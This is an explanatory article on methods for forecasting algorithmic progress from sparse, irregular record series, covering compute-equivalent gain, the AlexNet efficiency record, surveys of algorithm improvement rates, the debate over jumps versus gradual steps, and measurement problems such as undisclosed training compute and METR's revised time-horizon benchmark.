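# Forecasting algorithmic progress from sparse and irregular records

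## What is measured, and what the records look like

Algorithmic progress is a reduction, through better methods, in the computation needed to reach a fixed result. Examples include a program that sorts the same list with half the operations, and a neural network that needs a tenth of the training computation to recognise photographs as well as an older one. Faster chips and bigger budgets do not count, because they don't reduce the number of operations needed. In AI, most estimates also include the effect of better training data, because a new model usually brings new methods and new data together. One writer at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, suspects that data accounts for most of the gain and prefers the name "software progress".

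Mathematical analysis can show how the work of sorting a list grows with its length, n. The work grows in proportion to n log n on average for quicksort, and to n² for many other methods. This kind of analysis is impractical for deep neural networks, so *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) proposed fixing a level of performance and counting the operations each successive method needs to reach it.

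People forecast this quantity for practical reasons. The security of an RSA encryption key depends on how much work it takes to factor a large number, so Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, extrapolated from about 25 years of improvements in factoring methods to recommend key sizes for the next 20 to 30 years. In regulation, *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires the European Commission to amend that threshold when algorithmic improvements make it out of date. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that dangerous models may eventually need so little computation that such thresholds stop working. Forecasts of AI itself also depend on the rate of algorithmic progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled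 whether AI research could accelerate by building on its own results, and attributed 45% of the uncertainty in the answer to the rate of efficiency progress, more than to all the other inputs combined.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Percentage scores on different tests do not compare well. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare improvements as unlike as a web browser for the model and a cleaner dataset, so they converted all of them into training computation. Their procedure goes like this:

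1. Train a model without the improvement, using an amount of computation C, and record its performance.
2. Train a model with the improvement, again using C, and record the higher performance.
3. Estimate the computation C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach that higher performance.
4. Divide. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain.

If the old method would need five times the computation to match the new one, the gain is 5. The gain depends on the test used to measure it. A calculator may give a gain of 20 on arithmetic and none on translation, whereas extra training tends to help on every task.

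Davidson and colleagues increase the old method's computation until it matches the new method's performance. Hernandez and Brown instead keep the old performance fixed and measure how little computation the new method needs to reach it. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that people often treat the two resulting ratios as the same. They are equal when the improvement divides the computation requirement by the same factor at every level of performance. Some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning that their gain grows with the training computation C. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore write the gain as a function of C rather than as a single number.

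Multiplying physical computation by the gain from better methods gives effective compute, roughly the computation the old methods would have needed to do what the new ones did. OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, compared the adjustment to correcting money for inflation, because a unit of computation achieved more in 2019 than in 2012. For the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018, Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in physical computation by a 25-fold gain from better methods to get a 7.5-million-fold growth in effective compute. They called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest, and it is, because the 25-fold gain was measured on image recognition, while the largest runs of 2018 did other things.

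*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, relies on effective compute but acknowledges that a single number cannot separate progress that achieves existing abilities with less compute from progress that makes new ones possible. The first kind may well be faster. Tadepalli's model uses the same term for the amount of research that a fixed stock of machines can do by running finished AI systems, excluding training.

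### Logarithms, and three ways to state a rate

Suppose a task needs 1,000 units of computation and better methods halve the requirement every year, to 500, 250 and then 125. On an ordinary chart, progress appears to slow because the yearly drops shrink from 500 to 250 to 125, even though the yearly factor is constant. The base-10 logarithms of the four numbers are 3.00, 2.70, 2.40 and 2.10, which fall by 0.30 each year.

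In general, if the requirement starts at C₀ and falls by a factor f every year, then after t years

C(t) = C₀ / fᵗ, and so log₁₀ C(t) = log₁₀ C₀ − t · log₁₀ f.

The second equation is a straight line in t. Its downward slope, g = log₁₀ f, is the rate of progress in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, so f = 10ᵍ. The halving time, in which the requirement falls by half, is (log₁₀ 2)/g, or about 0.301/g years (3.61/g months).

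| Yearly factor | Orders of magnitude per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 0.15 | 24 months |
| 2 | 0.30 | 12 months |
| 3 | 0.48 | 7.6 months |
| 10 | 1.00 | 3.6 months |

The top row is the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, taken as a doubling every two years. Epoch AI's review of language models suggests several-fold progress per year, with very wide error bars, which would put them around the bottom two rows.

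Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, which matters when a forecast combines several trends. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) multiplies yearly factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which it rounds down to 10. In orders of magnitude, the calculation is 0.176 + 0.398 + 0.477 = 1.051. Logarithms also make it easier to double a rate of progress correctly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one of its thresholds at double the expected rate, and a footnote works through an example in which computation and efficiency each grow threefold a year, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling that rate gives a factor of 81 a year, not 18, because two years' progress now happens in one. On the logarithmic scale, the yearly gain simply doubles from 0.954 to 1.908.

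### The AlexNet record, 2012 to 2019

The neural network AlexNet set off the wave of interest in deep learning with its 2012 result on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hernandez and Brown used its accuracy as their fixed target, which meant that the correct label had to be among a network's five best guesses for 79.1% of test images. They then trained later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the computation each one used to match AlexNet. They calculated this by multiplying the operations per image, the images per pass through the data, and the number of passes. AlexNet needed 90 passes. EfficientNet-b0, the last in the series, needed 4, and each pass used half as much computation, so it used 44 times less in total.

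OpenAI published the dated records. The unit of compute is the teraflop/s-day, which is the number of operations a machine does in a day at a trillion operations per second. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

| Network | Date | Teraflop/s-days | Fall since AlexNet | Orders of magnitude | Months since last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 3.1 | 1× | 0 | – |
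| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 0.71 | 4.3× | 0.63 | 27.5 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 0.28 | 11× | 1.04 | 31 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 0.15 | 21× | 1.32 | 2.5 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 0.12 | 25× | 1.40 | 12 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 0.069 | 44× | 1.64 | 11 |

The average rate between the two endpoints is the base-10 logarithm of 44, which is 1.64, divided by the seven years between them. That gives 0.235 orders of magnitude per year, equivalent to a yearly factor of 1.72 and a halving time of 15.4 months. Hernandez and Brown report 16 months. Moore's law would have given a factor of 11 over the same period.

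The factor of 44 depends partly on how long AlexNet was trained. The network had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its designers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30 and the halving time about 17 months. Reducing the factor by a third changes the rate only slightly because the rate depends on the factor's logarithm. The estimates for individual improvements are less robust. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the learning-rate schedules of the newer networks, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. Three of the five improvements in the table are smaller than that.

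There are also reasons to think the figure is too low. The count starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's own contribution, and Hernandez and Brown suspect that a gain of 100 times or more can go uncounted when a new ability first appears. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) criticizes the use of AlexNet's accuracy as the target because it is a low bar, and a higher one would tend to show faster progress.

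### The staircase

In the AlexNet data, the record at any date is the lowest amount of computation that anyone has yet shown to be enough. It changes only when a better result appears, so it stays flat between drops when plotted against time. A straight line summarises these steps but doesn't show them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies the same rule to more recent AI models, and counts those that need less computation than any earlier model in the set. The dated list of such results is a record series.

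Research can advance while the record stays flat. Hernandez and Brown measured sixteen networks, and ten of them never held the record. One of these, ResNet-50, from 2015, eventually reached far higher accuracy than AlexNet but took nearly twice as much computation as GoogLeNet to reach AlexNet's level. Its main idea, the residual connection, lets a signal skip layers of the network and was later used in ShuffleNet, which did set a record. This advance came during the longest gap in the series but did not affect the record until two years later. The record also depends on what researchers tried and which results OpenAI found. Only AlexNet's designers had tuned a network for that level of accuracy, and OpenAI asked outsiders to submit efficient results because it believed it had missed some.

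A jump is a single improvement that is large compared with an ordinary year's progress. GoogLeNet was a jump because its improvement of 0.63 orders of magnitude equaled about 2.7 years of progress at the average rate. ShuffleNet v2's improvement of 0.08, about four months' worth, was too small to count. A plateau is a long period in which no one sets a new record, such as the 31 months before MobileNet.

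An unfinished gap is the time since the latest record when the next one has not yet arrived. At the start of 2017, this series had gone more than 27 months without an improvement. MobileNet ended the gap three and a half months later, but that could not have been predicted from the series. Statisticians call an unfinished gap censored because only its minimum length is known.

A structural break is a lasting change in a trend's level or slope, and the estimated date of the change is the breakpoint. Four of the five AlexNet improvements arrived in the last 25 months of the seven years, which might suggest a break around the spring of 2017. This clustering might also reflect chance, or the lag between an idea and its use at this particular accuracy. Hernandez and Brown said that gains of only about a factor of two every five years would persuade them of a slowdown. That is 0.06 orders of magnitude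 per year, roughly a quarter of the rate they had measured.

### Three difficulties, and an invented series

A forecaster has few points to work with in such a record. The AlexNet series, one of the better ones, has six dates and five improvements. The same project had only two dates for the accuracy of ResNet-50. Fits to a handful of points can be badly wrong. Epoch AI mentions one that implied 30,000-fold progress per year.

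The points are also unevenly spaced. Gaps between records in the AlexNet series range from eleven weeks to 31 months, so the estimated rate of progress depends on whether the measurement period starts or ends just before a record or just after it.

The process may also change while the record accumulates. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, assume a constant exponential rate, as most work in the area does, and it is hard to do otherwise with sparse data. But the effort behind the rate has not been constant. Private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and Hernandez and Brown think this growth probably helped sustain the pace of progress they observed. If so, the rate depends partly on investment, which can speed up or run out.

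A small invented series has all three difficulties and makes the arithmetic easy to check. No real task lies behind it.

| Year | Computation needed (units) | log₁₀ | Years since last record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3 | – |
| 3 | 100 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

It is now year 12, and the task still needs 1 unit. Each improvement is exactly one order of magnitude, which is more regular than in any real record, so only the timing is irregular. The series has three completed waits, of 3, 2 and 5 years, and an unfinished one that has lasted 2 years.

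## How often algorithms have improved in the past

A forecaster who has only a few records for one task can begin with how often algorithms for other tasks have improved. Sherry and Thompson (2021) made the first broad count in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* They used 57 leading textbooks from 11 areas of computer science, one per area for each decade since the 1960s, except where an area had no early textbooks. From these they listed 113 problems that the textbook writers thought important, and they traced the improvements through more than 1,100 research papers. They call all the algorithms that solve one problem a family. For example, the family for sorting a list by comparing its items has 18 members.

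An algorithm counts as an improvement only if it lowers the rate at which worst-case running time grows with the input size, n, for example from n² to n log n. Spreading the same work over more processors, using less memory, or settling for an approximate answer doesn't count. By this standard, algorithm families have averaged 1.44 improvements since their first algorithm.

Rates of improvement varied widely around that average. Just under half of the families barely improved, even on large inputs. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because the first algorithm took exponential time and a later one took polynomial time. For an input of 100 items, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰ operations and n³ is a million, so a single discovery of this kind can cut the number of operations by 24 orders of magnitude. Sherry and Thompson contrast the smooth progress of computer chips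 with the "large, but infrequent" improvements in algorithms.

Improvements were most common in the 1970s, when 34% of the algorithm families already known improved. If the chance was the same every year, it was about 4% a year, or an average wait of 24 years for any one family. The rate has fallen since then, and Sherry and Thompson aren't sure why. Some algorithms may have reached their theoretical limit, the easy discoveries may already have been made, or researchers may have turned to approximate methods.

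### Why the answer depends on problem size

A slower-growing running time is worth more on a bigger input. Cutting the time from n to log₂ n saves a factor of 2 when n is 4, and a factor of 4 when n is 16. In nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, the total improvement is 15-fold for 100 items and about 4 million-fold for 100 million. Sherry and Thompson therefore calculated each family's average yearly improvement at three sizes, using

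yearly improvement = (old operations / new operations)^(1/t) − 1,

where t is the number of years. They then compared the results with a standard measure of chip performance. The last two columns below convert their medians into orders of magnitude and halving times.

| Problem size (n) | Families that outpaced hardware | Median improvement per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Halving time |
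|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% | 0.025 | 12 years |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 0.061 | 5 years |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 0.107 | 2.8 years |

Even at a billion items, the median family improved less than half as fast as the AlexNet series. But a slightly different list of problems could change the median considerably, because nearly half of the families had improvement rates close to zero and the median family lies just outside that group.

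The maximum subarray problem illustrates how one family of algorithms develops. The task is to find the consecutive stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum, and it has uses in genetics. Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 and gave a brute-force solution.

| Date | Algorithm | Running time | Steps for n = 1,000 | Steps for n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Grenander, brute force | n³ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁸ |
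| By 1979 | Grenander | n² | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| By 1979 | Shamos | n log n | 10⁴ | 2 × 10⁷ |
| 1982 | Kadane | n | 10³ | 10⁶ |

The same three improvements reduce the running time by 6 orders of magnitude for a thousand numbers and by 12 for a million. Nobody has improved the running time since 1982, and nobody can improve its growth rate, because any algorithm has to read every number at least once. For a million numbers, the average rate of improvement is 2.4 orders of magnitude per year if the forecaster ends the measurement period in 1982, and 0.24 if it ends in 2026.

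These counts ignore constant factors, so an algorithm that takes 4n steps looks the same as one that takes n. This could mislead, because the theoretically fastest methods for multiplying matrices have such large constants that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has implemented them. To check, they reconstructed fuller step counts for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families and found almost the same improvements. Ignoring constants therefore seems to make little difference for most families, though it may matter more for those they couldn't reconstruct. They also count a move from one exponential running time to another as no improvement, on the grounds that the problem was too big to solve before and still is.

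### Measured performance in six domains

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, tracked the performance of working programs from year to year. The table below shows the progress in each of the six domains, with chess and Go on separate rows.

| Domain | Pace | Contribution of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability solvers | 5–15% a year | Little, since the competition's machines hardly changed |
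| Chess | 50 Elo rating points a year, over four decades | About half, very uncertain |
| Go | One stone of handicap a year, over three decades | About half |
| Factoring | 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear |
| Mixed integer programming | Speed doubled each year | None, since the tests used modern machines throughout |
| Physics simulation | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

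A satisfiability solver looks for values that make a logical formula true. Grace compared the best times on 189 practical or handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive solver competitions between 2007 and 2011. On average, a problem took 35% less time after two years, or 19% less per year, which is somewhat better than the range in her summary. Some problems hardly changed, some took a small fraction of their old time, and a few took two to ten times longer. The gains were again larger on problems that had taken longer to solve, at 24% a year for those that had taken over 100 seconds and 9% for those that had taken under a second.

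Chess programs' ratings rose steadily from the 1960s until 2008. Then a new version of the engine Rybka brought a large jump, after which there was almost no progress up to 2013. Progress in Go was less even. In a series of challenge matches against strong young players, the handicap that the best program needed to win dropped from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but did not change during another three-year period.

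In factoring, the record grew from numbers of about 20 digits in the 1970s to more than 200. But the computing time spent on each record also rose about ten-thousandfold after 1990, so Grace couldn't isolate the effect of better methods. In mixed integer programming, which covers optimisation problems where some quantities must be whole numbers, the evidence comes from running successive versions of one commercial solver, released between 1991 and 2007, on the same 1,852 problems. Some versions brought more than five times as much progress as others. In physics, better algorithms sped up simulations of model magnetic systems by seven orders of magnitude between 1970 and 1995, while hardware contributed three. That figure comes from a report that argued for funding such simulations, so this is probably one of the better cases.

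The machine learning results depend heavily on the choice of scale. The accuracy of programs that parse sentences rose only from about 90% in 1992 to 93.2% in 2008, but their errors fell by about a third, though the tests also changed over the period. Grace points out that progress which slows on one measure always accelerates on some other. Computer vision was already improving faster. According to the neural network researcher Yann LeCun, AlexNet stunned the field with an error rate of 15% when everyone else had 25%. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), a page from a research group that Grace helped to found, adds that machine learning has sped up since her report.

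Overall, Grace found fairly smooth progress on a scale of years, with yearly gains that were "rarely zero", while Sherry and Thompson found no improvement in half of the algorithm families they surveyed. Most of this apparent conflict arises because they counted different things. Every known algorithm for satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case, so a solver could double in speed every year for decades and still score zero by Sherry and Thompson's method. The same is true of mixed integer programming. Grace's figures also average over many problems, or describe programs with many parts, which smooths out the jumps in individual problems or parts.

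The choice of domains also matters. Grace looked for areas where progress was easy to measure, which tend to be areas where people are competing to make it. She warns about this and suggests treating many of her estimates as optimistic. Sherry and Thompson included any problem covered in a textbook, whether or not anyone was still working on it.

An AI benchmark is closer to Grace's domains, because it measures working programs and attracts a lot of effort. But a record series for one fixed target benefits little from averaging. The AlexNet series, for example, had a 31-month plateau even though the field was clearly active.

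### Allowing approximate answers

Sherry and Thompson left out algorithms that give approximate answers, which for some problems are much faster than exact ones. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of stops. Finding the shortest trip for one case with 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An algorithm that guarantees a trip no more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest can handle 100,000 stops in minutes.

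Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, asked how common such cases are. They started from a slightly longer version of the earlier list, with 118 problems. They found no approximation algorithms for 60 of them, and none that were relevant and properly analysed for another 30. The remaining 28 problems had 332 approximation algorithms in total.

Approximation has substantially improved the growth rate for about a fifth of the 118 problems. Fewer problems benefit when Li and colleagues compare the best approximate method with the best exact one at a given problem size and express the gain as a yearly rate since the family began. On that measure, 85–90% of problems show no noticeable speedup, a few show more than 1,000% a year, and very few fall in between. Approximation also raises the share of problems solvable in linear time from 35% to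 43%. Between a quarter and a third of the problems with no known polynomial-time exact method gain a polynomial-time approximate one.

Loosening the permitted error further moves only one problem, set cover, into a faster class. Set cover is the problem of finding the fewest sets that together include every item, and it becomes fast only if the error may grow with the logarithm of the input size. The gain is more modest for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. A 1999 method that can overestimate a path's length by up to two steps cuts the running time from V³ to V^2.5 · √(log V), where V is the number of points. For a million points, that is roughly a 200-fold gain, ignoring constants.

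Exact algorithms improved most in the 1970s, but approximation has brought improvements on 8–12% of the problems in every decade since. Some of the apparent slowdown after the 1970s therefore reflects researchers working on approximation instead. This shift can't explain all of the slowdown, since most problems gained nothing from approximation. Li and colleagues also cite evidence that around half of the problems already have an exact algorithm whose growth rate can't be improved.

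Comparing dates in a record series requires fixing the permitted error first, as Hernandez and Brown did with AlexNet's accuracy. Loosening the requirement partway through a series can look like a sudden improvement in the algorithms.

### Jumps or small steps

In 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI risk researchers, argued about whether technology advances mainly in small steps or in jumps. They were mostly interested in how suddenly powerful AI would arrive, but their disagreement applies to any series of records.

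Christiano thought that a measure improves fairly steadily when many people are working hard to improve it. New ideas do appear suddenly, but the first version is usually worse than the established method, and people can see the idea coming while others improve it enough to catch up. Large jumps happen mostly in small or neglected fields. One defender of this view guessed that big jumps account for about 10% of progress, on a logarithmic scale, on the problems people care about.

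Yudkowsky replied that steady inputs do not guarantee steady results. For example, a chain reaction in a nuclear reactor dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones and grows without limit at 1.001. He argued that the Go program AlphaGo broke the trend in playing strength even though it contained little that was new. He also suspected that people who expect smooth curves can always find one afterwards by choosing the right quantity to plot.

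Go is the best test case the two of them discussed. Christiano took the earlier pace to be about 200 Elo points a year, close to Grace's figure of one stone a year. By 2017 a later version of AlphaGo was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier pace, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, so it came 11 years early. Christiano lowered this to about 10 years after allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings. He attributed the jump to how little effort had gone into Go before DeepMind took it up. This explanation is plausible but hard to refute, because almost any breakthrough seems to come from a neglected field if one defines the field narrowly enough.

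If progress is gradual, a record series in a busy field should contain many improvements, each a small share of the total, and they should get smaller as the field grows. If progress comes mostly from jumps, one or two improvements should account for most of the total, and they should be hard to predict from the earlier trend. A simple check is to measure progress in orders of magnitude and calculate the largest improvement's share of the total. That share is 38% in the AlexNet series (0.63 out of 1.64) and 50% for the maximum subarray problem on a million numbers (6 out of 12).

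Those shares sound high, but chance alone would produce them. If one breaks a stick at random into k pieces, the longest piece has an average share of

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) / k,

which is 46% for five pieces and 61% for three. Both series are a little more even than that. So neither of them can settle the argument, and a forecaster should be suspicious of anyone who reads a pattern of jumps into five data points.

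The larger datasets support different views depending on what they measure. Theoretical running times fit the jumps view well, since most of the progress comes from a few enormous improvements in a minority of algorithm families. Measured performance in Grace's busier domains fits the gradual view, except for Rybka in 2008 and AlphaGo. Language models are an awkward case for Christiano's view because they attract enormous effort, yet a few innovations may account for most of their measured gains.

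Christiano and Yudkowsky managed to agree on one bet. In early 2022 Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Google and OpenAI both announced gold-level results in 2025. The two had agreed that this outcome would count as one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's side, since he had given it at least twice the probability. It is weak evidence about jumps in particular. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and that the sixth was far beyond any system. The same systems could have missed the medal on a slightly different set of problems.

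### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the new one. The choice of cases can determine the forecast. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 technological trends. Twenty had at least one jump worth ten or more years of earlier progress, and 15 had one worth a century or more. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, applied a stricter test to 37 trends and found ten events that clearly exceeded a century's progress.

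The rate of 53% (20 out of 38) is not a good estimate of the chance that a new technology will have a jump, because the investigators collected cases that already looked as if they might contain one. Measuring jumps in years also makes them easier to find in fields that improve slowly. A 1.8-fold gain is a ten-year jump for a family that improves by 6% a year, while a ten-year jump where speed doubles every year requires a gain of about 1,000-fold.

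Famous successes distort the rate in the same way. In 2010 a council of scientific advisers to the US president wrote that gains from algorithms in many areas had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Sherry and Thompson explain in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft of their study, that the council relied on one example from linear programming. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. The algorithms therefore improved by 0.31 orders of magnitude per year, five times the rate of the median family at a million items. Grace thought that someone had very likely picked the problem because it showed a large speedup. She also reports that in a different type of linear programming, algorithms brought a 3,300-fold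 gain before 2004 and then very little up to 2011, so even a real success may be a poor guide to later progress.

Within the field of satisfiability solvers, two sources give very different rates of progress. A researcher's retrospective collection of examples, chosen to illustrate fast progress, includes a problem that took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. That is an improvement of 0.75 orders of magnitude per year, though faster machines may account for part of it. The 19% annual reduction in the competitions is equivalent to 0.09 orders of magnitude per year.

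The best protection against choosing cases because they improved is to list them before looking at how much they improved, as Sherry and Thompson did by starting from textbooks. Competitions come close to this because the organisers choose the problems in advance. The cases should also resemble the one being forecast in what is measured, the size of the problem, and how much effort people were putting in at the date of the forecast. They have to include families of algorithms that people were actively working on at that stage but that later stalled.

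The invented series from the first section has had three improvements in ten years. The average textbook family has had 1.44 in its whole history, so textbook families as a whole improve too slowly to be a good comparison. Families with several recent improvements are a closer match, but being one of them does not guarantee a fourth improvement. The maximum subarray problem would easily have qualified in 1984, with three improvements in its first five years and none in the two years since, but its growth rate could not be improved any further.

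## Making scattered results comparable

Before fitting a line to a record, a forecaster has to decide which results to include and convert them to the same units. These decisions alone can change the estimated rate of progress several-fold.

Fixing the result, as Hernandez and Brown did, gives an answer in orders of magnitude straight away. Fixing the computation instead gives an answer in points on a test, which the forecaster then has to convert into a compute-equivalent gain:

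gain in orders of magnitude = points gained at the fixed budget / points gained from ten times the computation.

If a new method adds 6 points to a score, and giving the old method ten times the computation adds 4, the new method's gain is equivalent to increasing computation by 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about 32-fold. This conversion works only where the score rises linearly with the logarithm of computation, which percentage scores stop doing as they approach 0% or 100%.

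Few AI models achieve the same result or use the same amount of computation in training, because developers rarely train a new model just to match an old one and they keep increasing the computation they use. Small recent models that match large old ones would be the best evidence of a fall in the computation needed, but they get less attention. In the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, its staff explain that they test the most capable models first, so their coverage of small ones is "spottier".

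### How hard a target to set

Holding the result fixed requires choosing a threshold, and the choice affects how large a newer method's saving looks. An old method's accuracy rises with more computation and then levels off. It can often reach an easy target with a little extra computation, so the saving looks small. A hard target might take an enormous amount or be impossible to reach, so the saving looks enormous or infinite. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the halving time for five levels of ImageNet accuracy, counting only a network's single best guess for each image. The last column converts their estimates.

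| Accuracy required | Halving time (months) | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 0.47 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 0.54 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 0.68 |
| 88% | 0.67 | 5.4 |

The bottom row implies a nearly 250,000-fold improvement every year. Recent top networks trained without extra images had reached only about 87%, so very few results can have contributed to that estimate. Moving the threshold between 60% and 84% changes the rate by less than half.

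AlexNet scored about 63% on this stricter count, so the top row sets a target close to the one Hernandez and Brown used. Yet Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 16 months, about twice the one in that row. Much of the gap probably comes from which networks each group included and how it counted their training. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that retraining old networks with modern software libraries hides some of the progress, but such libraries mostly make operations run faster without changing their number. A forecaster should choose the threshold before calculating any rates, then repeat the calculation with an easier target and a harder one.

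### Which results to count, and when

Records show what the best methods can do, so they are the natural choice for forecasting the frontier. But test scores are noisy, and a model whose score came out too high is more likely to count as a record. Using all results reduces this problem but brings in models whose developers had other aims, such as a low price. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the kind of record used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tracks both the models that set records for needing little computation and the most capable models at each date, and finds slower progress with the latter.

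Erdil and Besiroglu used all results, but took at most three of the best models from each paper so that a paper with twenty variants would not dominate the data. They also left out later re-implementations, because they found the reported performance unreliable, and networks designed by automated search, because these probably respond differently to scale. Excluding networks designed by automated search would remove EfficientNet-b0 from the AlexNet series. The average rate would barely change, from 0.235 to 0.233 orders of magnitude per year (1.40 over six years). But the series would lose one of its five improvements, and in May 2019, when the full series has a new record, a forecaster would have seen a gap that had lasted eleven months and was still open.

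A distilled model looks more efficient than it is because it learns from the outputs of a larger model whose training isn't included in its own computation count. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves such models out when relating capability to computation.

Each result also needs a date, which should be when researchers finished or published the method rather than when someone tested it. Hernandez and Brown measured GoogLeNet years after its release but still dated it to September 2014. A constant delay between finishing and publishing shifts the whole series without changing its slope, while an uneven delay changes the gaps between results. If researchers in the invented series had finished the year-5 improvement in year 4, the waits would be 3, 1 and 6 years instead of 3, 2 and 5, but the average rate would stay at 0.30 orders of magnitude per year. If they had instead finished the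 year-10 record in year 9, the average rate would rise to 0.33.

### Undisclosed training computation

If the developer has published a network's design, a forecaster can count the operations, as Hernandez and Brown did for the AlexNet record. If the count covers only the forward pass, which turns an input into an output, the forecaster needs to multiply it by 3. Training also involves a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass.

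If the developer has described the hardware, there is another route:

training computation = training time in seconds × number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. Erdil and Besiroglu often assumed 0.3 when they had no better estimate. For a hypothetical run of 30 days on 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, this assumption gives 7.8 × 10²³ operations. If the true utilisation was 0.4, the run used 1.04 × 10²⁴. The difference is 0.12 orders of magnitude, which is small for a record that spans many orders of magnitude but larger than ShuffleNet v2's improvement of 0.08.

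Many developers disclose neither a model's design nor the hardware used to train it. Epoch AI attaches a confidence rating, defined by 90% intervals, to the estimates in its model database, so a forecaster can carry the uncertainty into later steps. Dropping the undisclosed models is riskier because the omissions aren't random. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) uses a sample in which 19 of 27 closed models have no estimate of training computation, including every closed model from 2026, while all 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, have one. Keeping only models with known computation therefore skews the record towards open models and older closed ones. Plotting results against release dates keeps every model in, but the slope then combines the effects of better methods and bigger budgets.

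### A test that changed: Time Horizon 1.1

The performance record would have gaps even if the data on computation were perfect. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. Once most models score near 100%, the test can no longer distinguish between them. Test makers also revise their benchmarks and rarely run the new version on every old model.

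METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, faced all of these problems with its time horizon measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled human would take. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 by adding 73 tasks and removing 15, and changed 53 others. The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR also switched to different testing software.

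METR remeasured only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the other 19 were no longer publicly available. Others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and some had been too far from the frontier at release to affect the trend. The results for five of the 14 show how unevenly the estimates changed.

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
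|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The trend became steeper because the estimates for early models fell and those for recent models rose. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which makes growth about 26% faster on a logarithmic scale, though the two trends use slightly different sets of models. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this stability is only weakly reassuring because METR had to use the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both trends.

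The new software explains little of the change. When METR ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software, the horizons were nearly identical (116 and 119 minutes for o3, for example). METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The added long tasks made the estimates for the best models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

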